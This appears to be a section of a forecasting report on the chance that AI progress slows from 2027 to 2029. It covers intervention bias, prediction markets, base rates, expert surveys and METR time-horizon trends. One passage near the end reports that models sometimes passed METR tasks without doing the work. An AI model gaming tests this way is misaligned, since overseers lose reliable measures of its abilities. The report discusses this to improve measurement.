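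In 220 of 1,000 illustrative futures, AI progress would stall without intervention. Governments or developers intervene in 10% of those 220, because there is little to alarm them, and in 50% of the other 780.

| | Intervention | No intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stall by default | 22 | 198 | 220 |
| Would not stall by default | 390 | 390 | 780 |
| Total | 412 | 588 | 1,000 |

Among the 588 futures without intervention, 198 stall, so the conditional forecast is 34%. The counterfactual forecast is 22%. Interventions cause no stalls in this example. The forecasts differ because conditioning on no intervention removes half of the futures with continued progress but only a tenth of those with a stall.

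A government deciding whether to halt AI development needs the 22% estimate, because it wants to know how AI would progress if nobody restrained it. If it used the 34%, it would overestimate the chance that the danger will pass by itself, because that figure includes the chance that other people will act on the danger.

The events of 2026 suggest that interventions come mainly when progress is fast. OpenAI slowed down partly because of what Astra could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave as his first reason for wanting a slower pace how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Checkpoint laws would write this link into legislation, because rapid progress would trigger them.

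The bias can also run the other way. A serious accident could frighten investors and legislators at once, making intervention more likely in futures where progress was about to stall anyway. If interventions came in 60% of stalling futures and 30% of the others, the conditional forecast would be 14%, below the same 22%. A forecaster can't correct for this by always adjusting in one direction.

### When an intervention comes first

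Timing causes a separate error, even if interventions are unrelated to the speed of progress. Suppose, again for illustration, that each year there is an 8% chance that a stall begins and an independent 20% chance of an intervention. This simplifies a stall into an event with a starting date, whereas the reference question is about growth over the whole window.

If intervention is ruled out, the chance that a stall begins within three years is

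1 − 0.92³ = 0.22

When interventions are possible, a stall and an intervention are competing events, and whichever comes first prevents us from observing the other as it would otherwise have happened. With yearly chances of 8% for a stall and 20% for an intervention, the chance that at least one happens within three years is 1 − (0.92 × 0.80)³, or 60%. Converted to steady rates, these yearly chances are 0.083 for a stall and 0.223 for an intervention. The stall's share of the combined rate is 27%, so a stall comes first in 27% of that 60%, or 16% of three-year windows. An intervention comes first in 44%, and neither happens in the remaining 40%.

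The answer to "Will progress stall before any intervention?" should therefore be 16%, even though the underlying chance of a stall is 22%. The lower number depends on politics as well as AI, and it would fall further if the yearly chance of intervention rose, even with no change in the technology.

When an intervention cuts a window short, statisticians call the window censored. The same thing happens in a medical study when a patient moves abroad after two years and the doctors know only that the patient survived that long. Recording that the patient never died would be wrong, but leaving the patient out of the study would discard two years of useful data.

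The usual solution is to divide the number of events by the time observed. In 100 windows like those above, forecasters would see about 16 stalls in 196 years of unrestricted progress. That is 0.083 stalls a year, which implies the correct 22% chance of a stall over three years. The method works only if observation is cut short for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If patients leave the study because they feel well, those who remain are sicker than average, and the estimated death rate is too high. Likewise, if governments intervene because AI is advancing quickly, the windows that run to the end contain a disproportionate number of stalls.

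### What conditional prediction markets measure

A prediction market would give the government the wrong number, even if its traders were well informed. In an ordinary market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price approximates the probability of the event. In a conditional market, the organisers refund all bets unless some condition is met. A market on the reference question would refund everyone after an intervention, so well-informed traders facing the 1,000 futures above would correctly pay 34 cents for a contract on a stall.

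Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, made the general argument. The pseudonymous blogger used a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets gave a 6% chance of a launch overall and a 5% chance of a declaration, which together imply the chance of a launch without one:

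(0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 0.054

Dynomight thought the prices probably meant that a no-fly zone would more than triple the danger. But the prices could be the same even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless, because declaring one would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might take other risks. Similarly, three years without an intervention would be a sign that AI had not alarmed anyone enough to act.

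Dynomight's second essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, examines futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional markets guide decisions. A market gives P(A|B), the chance of A when one observes B, but a decision needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if one brings B about. The difference remains even when the market's price settles the decision. For example, contracts might pay $1 if a coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract and refund the bets on the other. Traders should pay more for coin B, although it is less likely to land heads, because they win if it always lands heads, and if somebody discovers before the close that it always lands tails, its price will collapse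 and they will get their money back.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve this in general. To see why, suppose two traders agree that 34% of futures without intervention stall. The first thinks that about 5% of the futures with an intervention would have stalled anyway, as in the table, and the second thinks 34% would have, so their counterfactual forecasts are 22% and 34%. But they will pay the same price, because they disagree only about futures in which they get a refund.

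In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the coin examples give badly biased prices but thought the problem avoidable. He argued that the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He would let people with inside information trade, and announce the time of a decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry about later information. Someone who doesn't yet know when to decide can hold a new market at each step, with "wait" as one of the options.

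A conditional market can work reasonably well for a single decision with a date, such as a parliament's vote on a two-year halt. If the market closes at the moment of the vote, there is no time for news to influence both the price and the result. Traders may still learn something from the vote about what the legislators privately know, which is why Hanson wants insiders to take part. But the condition "no intervention from 2027 to 2029" depends on hundreds of later choices by governments and companies, and they will make nearly all of them after seeing how fast AI has progressed. Hanson's defence of futarchy could therefore be right without making a market on the reference question reliable.

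Both writers agree that random decisions remove the bias. Dynomight suggests that the organisers roll a 20-sided die. On 19 of the results, they refund all bets and decide however they like, and on the last they let a coin decide. No government is likely to accept even a small chance that a coin toss will decide whether to halt AI development, and one government could not randomise what all the others do. Randomisation suits smaller, repeated choices, such as which training runs receive an extra inspection.

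Dynomight also suggests running separate markets for different values of a third factor, which here could be the ECI gain in 2027. If interventions respond mainly to recent progress, futures with and without an intervention in 2028 should be more alike when their 2027 gains are the same. Dynomight distrusts the idea because it works only if one includes every factor that affects both the intervention and the outcome, and leaves out factors that the intervention affects.

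For the reference question, the most practical remedy is to ask people about mechanisms. A survey can ask how likely progress is to stall if nobody restricts it, what would cause the stall, and how likely an intervention is in futures where progress would stall and in futures where it wouldn't. If the answers to the probability questions are 22%, 10% and 50%, readers can calculate both the conditional and the counterfactual forecast. Nobody can score the counterfactual forecast directly if an intervention occurs, but readers can see which assumption produces it, and events will test some of the survey answers, such as whether governments act after years of rapid progress.

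### Wording for the clause

The following text completes the rules of the reference question.

An intervention is a restriction on training, using or releasing frontier AI models, adopted to make AI safer or to control its development. The restriction can come from a government, a group of states or developers, or a single developer, but it must be adopted after the question opens on 1 January 2027.

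1. Laws, export controls and published commitments already in force on that date are part of the default. A stricter version adopted later is an intervention.
2. Shortages of money, chips, electricity or data are part of the default. So are official limits on electricity or building, unless the authority gives the control of AI as a reason.
3. A developer's pause counts only if the developer announces it publicly and gives safety or security as the reason. A law counts from the day it first delays a frontier model.
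4. A gain of 21 points or more resolves the question No, whatever interventions took place.
5. If the gain is smaller, the resolver adds 14 points a year for all the time during which an intervention was in effect, counting overlapping ones once. A withheld release counts only if it is still in effect on 31 December 2029. If the total remains below 21 points, the answer is Yes. Otherwise the resolver annuls the question.
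6. Forecasters give the probability of a slowdown if intervention were ruled out. They also give the probability of an intervention in futures that would slow by default, and in futures that would not.

Under the first rule, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and the delay it has announced into January are part of the default. A law extending the wait to 60 or 90 days would be an intervention. The fourth rule is based on the assumption that restrictions slow progress, so a gain of 21 points under restrictions would normally have been at least as large without them.

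To illustrate the fifth rule, suppose developers pause for a total of ten weeks, which adds 2.7 points. If the measured gain is 17 points, the adjusted gain is 19.7 and the question resolves Yes. If the measured gain is 19, the adjusted gain is 21.7 and the question is annulled. A two-year halt adds 28 points, so any measured gain below 21 would annul the question. In that case, the organisers can still compare the index's gains before the halt with what each forecaster expected for those years.

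## Starting from base rates, past predictions and expert surveys

A forecaster estimating how likely AI progress is to slow without restrictions needs a starting number before studying chips, data or algorithms. This number usually comes from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The main difficulty is choosing those cases, known as the reference class. AI can be compared with other fast-improving technologies, with its own history of lost funding, or with the long-run growth in training compute, and these comparisons give different answers.

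### How predictable technology trends have been

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a technology's future cost can be forecast by extending its past trend. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible past date for each technology, they forecast later costs using the trend over the five latest yearly changes, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

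They worked with the logarithm of cost, so that a steady percentage fall is a straight line. In their model, each year's change is the trend plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shocks, so errors build up. The expected squared error, in units of the technology's own yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, which costs more with every year. The first factor allows for having estimated the variance from few observations. For a three-year forecast the formula gives 9.6 with five past changes and 4.1 with sixteen. With three or fewer it gives no finite answer at all, which is a warning to anyone who extends the ECI's 14 points a year from yearly data, since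 that trend began only in September 2024.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because a slow year tends to follow a slow year. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ at 0.63 for every technology, the model fitted the errors at all horizons within the statistical uncertainty. The second bracket then becomes A/(1 + θ²), with

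A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

This model can be used to estimate how likely a technology is to make less than half of its usual progress over the next three years, which is a version of the reference question. The last two columns below show the model's results for five technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates and measuring progress as the fall in the logarithm of cost.

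| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Chance of less than half the trend | Chance of less than a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 13% | 5% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| Genome sequencing | 13 | 57% | 27% | 19% |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 33% | 26% |

The chance of a slowdown depends more on how steady a trend is than on how fast it is. Sequencing costs fell fastest, but the yearly change varied by almost as much as its average, so a slow three years would not be very surprising. Solar modules have become cheaper for decades, yet under the model they still have a one in three chance of a slow three-year period. Such a period doesn't mean that the trend has ended. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile. A technology that improved as fast as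 transistors, with the volatility typical for that speed, would have a 21% chance of a slowdown.

These figures are probably somewhat low. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete series, including the years they later forecast, so a technology that improved for a decade and then stopped was more likely to be among the 13 they dropped. Nobody can screen the ECI this way, because its future values are still unknown. However, the forecasts showed no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. Progress was slightly slower than predicted only beyond that, so a three-year forecast needs no general correction for optimism.

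Extrapolating by a second method adds less information than it appears to. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units ever produced, while Moore's law relates it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Forecasts that extend the ECI by date and by training compute are likewise likely to fail together.

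### What to compare AI with

Whether a technology seems to have slowed can depend on the measure, as it did with processors. For decades, smaller transistors allowed chips to run at higher clock speeds without using more power. That stopped around 2005, and the performance of a single processor core fell behind its trend. But manufacturers kept adding transistors, which they used to put several cores on each chip. In 2004, extrapolating from the previous 20 years would have worked for transistor counts but missed a clear break in clock speeds.

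Which of these resembles AI depends partly on one's view of how technology develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about the future of AI come more from such views of history than from technical facts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off, but expects a faster-improving one to replace it each time. On that view, the right reference class is computing as a whole, which has kept improving through several changes of method. A sceptic would choose single technologies such as clock speed. As an example of how the first approach can go wrong, Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

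AI has had two winters, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised and funders withdrew. Excluding the winters themselves, 58 years have passed since the field got its name in 1956. Two winters starting in that time implies about a 10% chance of a new one starting in any three years. But the ECI measures the best system, not funding. The comparison may be too pessimistic because AI products now earn large revenues, which the expert systems of the 1980s never did. It may also be too optimistic, because a developer that needs several times more compute every year cannot keep working through a funding cut the way a small university group could in 1975.

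The third candidate is the growth of training compute. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), the compute used for frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Suppose this means 16 years without a break, where a break is a halving of the growth rate. A record with no breaks can't mean that breaks are impossible, and Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way to get a probability from it. The rule starts by treating every yearly chance of a break, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, and then updates on the record. After n years without a break, the chance that the next year also passes without one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For three more years after the first 16, that is

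17/18 × 18/19 × 19/20 = 17/20

so the chance of at least one break is 3/20, or 15%.

Counting in months instead of years makes little difference, giving 16%. The starting assumption matters more. It treats a 90% yearly chance of a break as just as likely as a 2% chance, which few people would have believed before seeing any data. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on yearly chances close to 0 or 100% and reduces the result to 8%.

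One could also dispute that the 16 years contain no break. The OECD figure describes growth over the whole period, which can hide a bad year. Epoch AI observed that training compute had grown little in the year to early 2026. If that counts as a break, the rule gives 28%, based on one break in 16 years.

| What the forecaster counts | Record | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts of AI winters | 2 in 58 years | 10% |
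| Breaks in compute growth | 0 in 16 years | 15% |
| Breaks in compute growth, including 2025 | 1 in 16 years | 28% |
| Slow periods in a technology as fast as transistors, with typical volatility | Model fitted to 53 technologies | 21% |
| Breaks in the current ECI trend | 0 in 2 years | 50% |

The last row uses the most relevant measure but gives the least useful estimate. Two years of data hardly change the rule's starting assumption, so the 50% comes almost entirely from that assumption.

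None of the rows describes exactly the event in the reference question. The 15% in the compute row covers a break in compute growth at any time before 2030, but a break in 2029 would come too late to keep the ECI gain below 21 points. If growth only halves, the break has to come at the very start of the window, and Laplace's rule gives just 1/18, or less than 6%, for a break in 2027. A later break would have to be more severe. The compute row also leaves out slowdowns in the ECI that are unrelated to compute, which could come from a lack of new methods, for example. The first error makes the 15% too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody can measure either one well. A starting probability of about 15% is reasonable, and anything between 10% and 25% would be easy to defend.

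### Earlier predictions of a wall

People have been predicting an end to fast AI progress for years, and their record is evidence too. In *AI and Compute* (2022), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that compute could not keep growing at the previous decade's rate for long, and that the slowdown might already have begun. It argued that training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused communication bottlenecks between the many processors that trained them. CSET expected better hardware and algorithms to help, but thought they were unlikely to make up the whole difference.

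CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold a year, so by this comparison the growth rate barely changed. CSET's paper looks more accurate against the 2018 estimate by OpenAI researchers that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year, because growth has been well below that. Either way, a policymaker who read the paper as a warning that AI was about to slow down would have been badly prepared for the next four years.

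A later CSET paper described sharply diminishing returns to scale. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%. Projections put a billion-dollar model at about 80% and a trillion-dollar model at only 90%. The paper also reported early signs that developers were slowing the growth of their largest models.

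Much of that pattern arises because pass rates can't exceed 100%. On an S-shaped curve like the one the ECI uses, the step from 80% to 90% is almost three times as large as the step from 75% to 80%. The larger step takes three tenfold increases in budget and the smaller one takes one, so each tenfold increase after the first $100 million adds about the same amount on that curve. CSET also noted that the record pass rates were already higher than its projections, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

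Others predicted that AI would lose funding and interest. In early 2023, William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that a new AI winter was coming, because AI systems were too unreliable, hardware would soon limit them, and they wouldn't be profitable enough. A blogger who replied to him put the chance of a winter by 2030 at only 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. That period has a few years left, but so far investment has risen. The capital expenditure of the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

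Two other people bet on a similar question. One staked $5,000 against the other's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, a bet that breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. The first thought the chance was about a quarter and the second about 4%. They defined a crash as meeting at least two of three criteria based on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By early 2026, reported revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the agreed levels for both 2025 and 2026, so the definition could no longer be met, and the second bettor asked for payment. The loser had thought a crash was most likely in investment, with subscription revenues mostly holding up. The bet therefore showed that a collapse in sales was a bad prediction, but tested the loser's main worry only indirectly.

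The latest warning came in November 2026 from *AI Goes Mainstream*, a report by an expert panel under the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, introduced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel writes that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is running short of new high-quality data and has become too expensive at the frontier. The panel adds that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that a backlash against data centres is growing in the United States. A week earlier, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Under the rules of the reference question, such votes would normally be part of the default.

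The panel expects better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase. This forecast is about where progress will come from, so the ECI could stay on its trend even if the panel is right. The reasoning models of 2024 are a precedent for such a shift. Another Stanford publication, HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), says that capabilities are advancing quickly.

Warnings about limits still deserve attention despite this record, because fast growth makes limits very hard to date. When compute grows fivefold a year, a limit that turns out to be 25 times higher than expected delays the slowdown by only two years. CSET could have been wrong by a factor of several hundred about how much compute the industry could afford and still have been right that growth must slow within the decade. The predictions also share most of their arguments, so their five failures aren't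 five independent tests. Still, forecasters who identify a real constraint usually can't say when it will take effect, and developers have repeatedly found another way to make progress when one became expensive. A new warning about costs or data should therefore raise the probability of a slowdown in a given three-year window by a few percentage points at most, unless it comes with measurements of how close the limit is.

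### Why plausible scenarios are not probabilities

The OECD paper describes four ways AI could develop by 2030. If progress stalls, capabilities stay near their late-2025 level. If it slows, AI can handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities. The OECD considers all four plausible and deliberately gives no probabilities.

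It interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The levels they expected for 2030 matched the second and third scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, including a halt for some and superintelligence for some. As a group, they had little confidence that they could predict the speed of progress.

The Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June 2026, grouped into three trajectories. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two, takes off in one and fully stalls in none. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so they are closer than most to a forecast without intervention, though other governments and the developers could still act. The report says that estimating likelihoods is outside its scope.

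Counting the scenarios in such sets is a poor way to estimate the probability of a slowdown or stall. It would give 50% for the OECD's set (two of four scenarios), 40% for the British set (two of five) and 33% for the three trajectories (one of three). These estimates address nearly the same question, and they differ only because the sets divide up the future differently. If the OECD had split its accelerating scenario into general AI and superintelligence, which its paper treats as variants, its figure would have fallen to 40% with no new evidence about AI.

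Counting scenarios can't show how likely an outcome is, because of how the British team chose them. For the first set, in 2023, it took five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed incoherent combinations until 13 were left, then asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. A scenario could therefore be chosen because it differed from the others, even if it was very unlikely, which is sensible when a government wants to test a policy against different futures. Being "plausible" is also a very weak requirement, since a person can call an outcome plausible whether they think its probability is 3% or 60%.

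The scenarios don't match the definition of a slowdown either. The OECD used information up to October 2025, and systems have improved considerably since. In the earlier illustration, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026 improves at the fastest rate that still counts as a slowdown. By the end of 2029 its horizon is about seven working weeks, which is longer than the month-long tasks in the OECD's third scenario, where progress continues. That scenario could therefore come true during a slowdown as the reference question defines it.

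To get a probability, a survey would have to give experts a complete set of outcomes that don't overlap and collect a percentage for each. LEAP's question on three scenarios came close, but it collected predictions of the panel's votes rather than probabilities of the scenarios.

### What the 2026 surveys imply

LEAP's more recent questions are more useful because several concern a measured quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from 20 April to 11 May. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, predicted 3.5. Panelists also predicted when the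 horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028.

The two expert medians together imply a severe slowdown, although nobody asked the experts about one. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, which would span the three years of the reference question even if the eight-hour model arrived on the first day of 2030. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the gain would be about 6 points, well below the 10.5-point threshold for a stall. The superforecasters' answers imply a gain of between 9 and 18 points, depending on when in 2028 the model arrives, which is a slowdown and possibly a stall.

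These numbers are not a reliable measure of the panel's opinion on slowdowns. The medians come from separate questions, and the median respondent on one may be far from the median on the other. Some respondents may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks reliably. People also tend to give round dates a few years away without checking what growth rate those dates imply. Still, an expert who thought a stall was very unlikely should have given a much earlier date than 2030.

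On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was nearly what the median expert had predicted for the end of December. From there, the time horizon would reach eight hours in about six months at the trend rate, or in about a year at half that rate.

A single strong model could be luck, but the panel has also raised its forecasts. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.4. These changes are small, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But good forecasters should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so a shift in one direction is a weak sign that the earlier forecasts were too low.

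The same survey asked which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040, but an obstacle to general intelligence needn't hold back the index. For example, if AI systems remained unable to learn from experience on the job, they might never replace a good professional in every occupation, as the survey's definition requires, yet their benchmark scores could keep rising for years. A lack of money would affect both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the panelists disagree about funding in their written explanations. Some see the high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble. Others expect AI agents to bring companies much higher revenues without more staff, which would justify the spending.

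The panel's answers deserve a small weight, enough to raise the starting probability of a slowdown from 15% to about 20%. Taken literally, the panel's dates would put that probability well above 50%, but its short-term forecasts looked too low. The survey is still worth counting because it covers several hundred informed people, most of whom seem to expect less progress than the trend. They could also be right about 2029 even if they underestimated progress over a few months, since the limits they have in mind may take years to appear.

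## Reading capability trends for signs of a slowdown

The starting probability of about 20% comes from other technologies, old predictions and expert surveys. Measurements of AI progress are more direct evidence, and up to late 2026 they show no lasting slowdown. How much this should lower the probability depends on whether a coming slowdown would already be visible and whether the tests can still detect one.

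### How the start date changes the trend

Epoch AI currently estimates that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. A single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises 11 points a year.

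The trend in METR's time horizon depends even more on the start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend using more tasks and published three doubling times. The table below extrapolates each from the illustrative 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with each doubling counted as 5 ECI points.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon at the end of 2029 | Equivalent ECI gain |
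|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | under five working months | 28 points |
| 2023 | 131 days | 8.4 | over two and a half working years | 42 points |
| 2024 | 89 days | 12.4 | over 40 working years | 62 points |

All three trends come from the same record, yet after three years the longest horizon is more than a hundred times the shortest. None of them implies a slowdown, since even the slowest adds more than 21 points. Growth at the 196-day pace would have to fall by a quarter to count as a slowdown, and growth at the 89-day pace by two-thirds.

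*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes the same comparison for software tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours). AI systems would be able to do them by the end of 2027 at the recent pace, or by the end of 2029 at the slower long-run pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by a few months at the recent pace and by around a year at the long-run pace, because slower growth takes longer to close the same gap.

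Starting the trend at a later date reflects current methods better but leaves fewer models to fit it to. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, largely because it lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential before it bends

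A common model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, γ is its ceiling, k is the initial proportional growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the horizon grows almost exponentially. Its proportional growth rate is k(1 − h/γ), so when the horizon is at 10% of its ceiling, the rate is only 10% below k. At t₀, the horizon is at half its ceiling, the rate is half of k, and only one doubling remains.

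Suppose the horizon follows a logistic curve and at first doubles 2.8 times a year, which corresponds to 14 ECI points a year. The ECI gain from 2027 to 2029 would then be below 21 points if the inflection comes before mid-2028, and below 10.5 points if it comes before about August 2027. With an inflection in mid-2028, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be at 5% of its ceiling and still growing at 95% of its initial pace. No existing measurement could detect a slowdown that small.

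The steady record is therefore good evidence against a bend in the recent past but weak evidence against one in 2028, so it justifies lowering the 20% by a percentage point or two. Progress could also slow without following a logistic curve, for example by continuing at a third of its old pace with no apparent ceiling, and past data would be even less useful for predicting that.

### The fit that put the bend in 2025

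Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where d is a model's release date and σ the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is the logistic curve in different notation. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Since the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection, it must have been roughly three and a half hours.

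The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede the comparison isn't fair, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds 289 to the total squared error, but missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4. The last few models therefore dominate the fit, and their horizons had been rising in a nearly straight line.

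A second version separates the abilities of the base model from those that reasoning training adds:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base-ability term b and the reasoning term r are both S-curves, and r is zero for models without reasoning. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning could keep the total growing as base abilities levelled off. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one bends, so a series of breakthroughs can look like one steady exponential. After the last curve bends, progress levels off unless another advance on the scale of reasoning arrives, and they leave it to experts in the field to estimate the chance of that.

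They acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to, used more parameters than METR, and had no independent evidence that the two parts multiply. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. They aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are and didn't offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later models have far exceeded the single curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a time horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to be conclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had changed its tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the change raised the ceiling by the same proportion,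 the ceiling would be about five and a half hours, still less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6. In May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* criticized the alarm that followed.

The two-part version did little better. Its projections matched METR's exponential until about July 2026. That exponential reaches a little over six hours by then if the time horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes. Since reasoning would be at its inflection point and base abilities well past theirs, the total could roughly double once more, to 12 or 13 hours. Mythos had passed that level before the predicted slowdown.

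These results refute the fitted ceilings, but progress could still come in a series of waves that eventually ends. Data from the rising part of an S-curve hardly constrain its ceiling, so anyone can refit the curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. A forecaster should ignore a published inflection date unless independent evidence, such as a shortage of some input, points to the same date.

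### When the tests run out before progress does

METR's time horizon can saturate just as single benchmarks do. METR's January set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the set as "now nearly saturated".

METR estimates a model's time horizon from which tasks it passes and fails. If a model passes almost all of them, there are too few failures to set a firm upper limit, which is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the measurement is. If several later models also pass almost every task, METR can report only the same lower limit for each, and the graph will flatten even if the models keep improving.

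Errors near the top can also exaggerate progress, because a few extra successes on long tasks can raise the estimate sharply. So Lee leaves open whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Cheating adds to the problem, because some tasks let a model pass without doing the work. METR removed or rewrote several of these tasks in January. It can count a run with cheating as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice gives a different horizon. The difference is largest for the best models, whose estimates depend on a handful of long tasks.

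Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether it had.

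Marcus points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress if one requires 80% or 95% success. But a stricter success rate can also falsely suggest a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, while its horizon at 80% was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Less than six months later, METR put Mythos at more than three hours at 80% success, although on the revised tasks.

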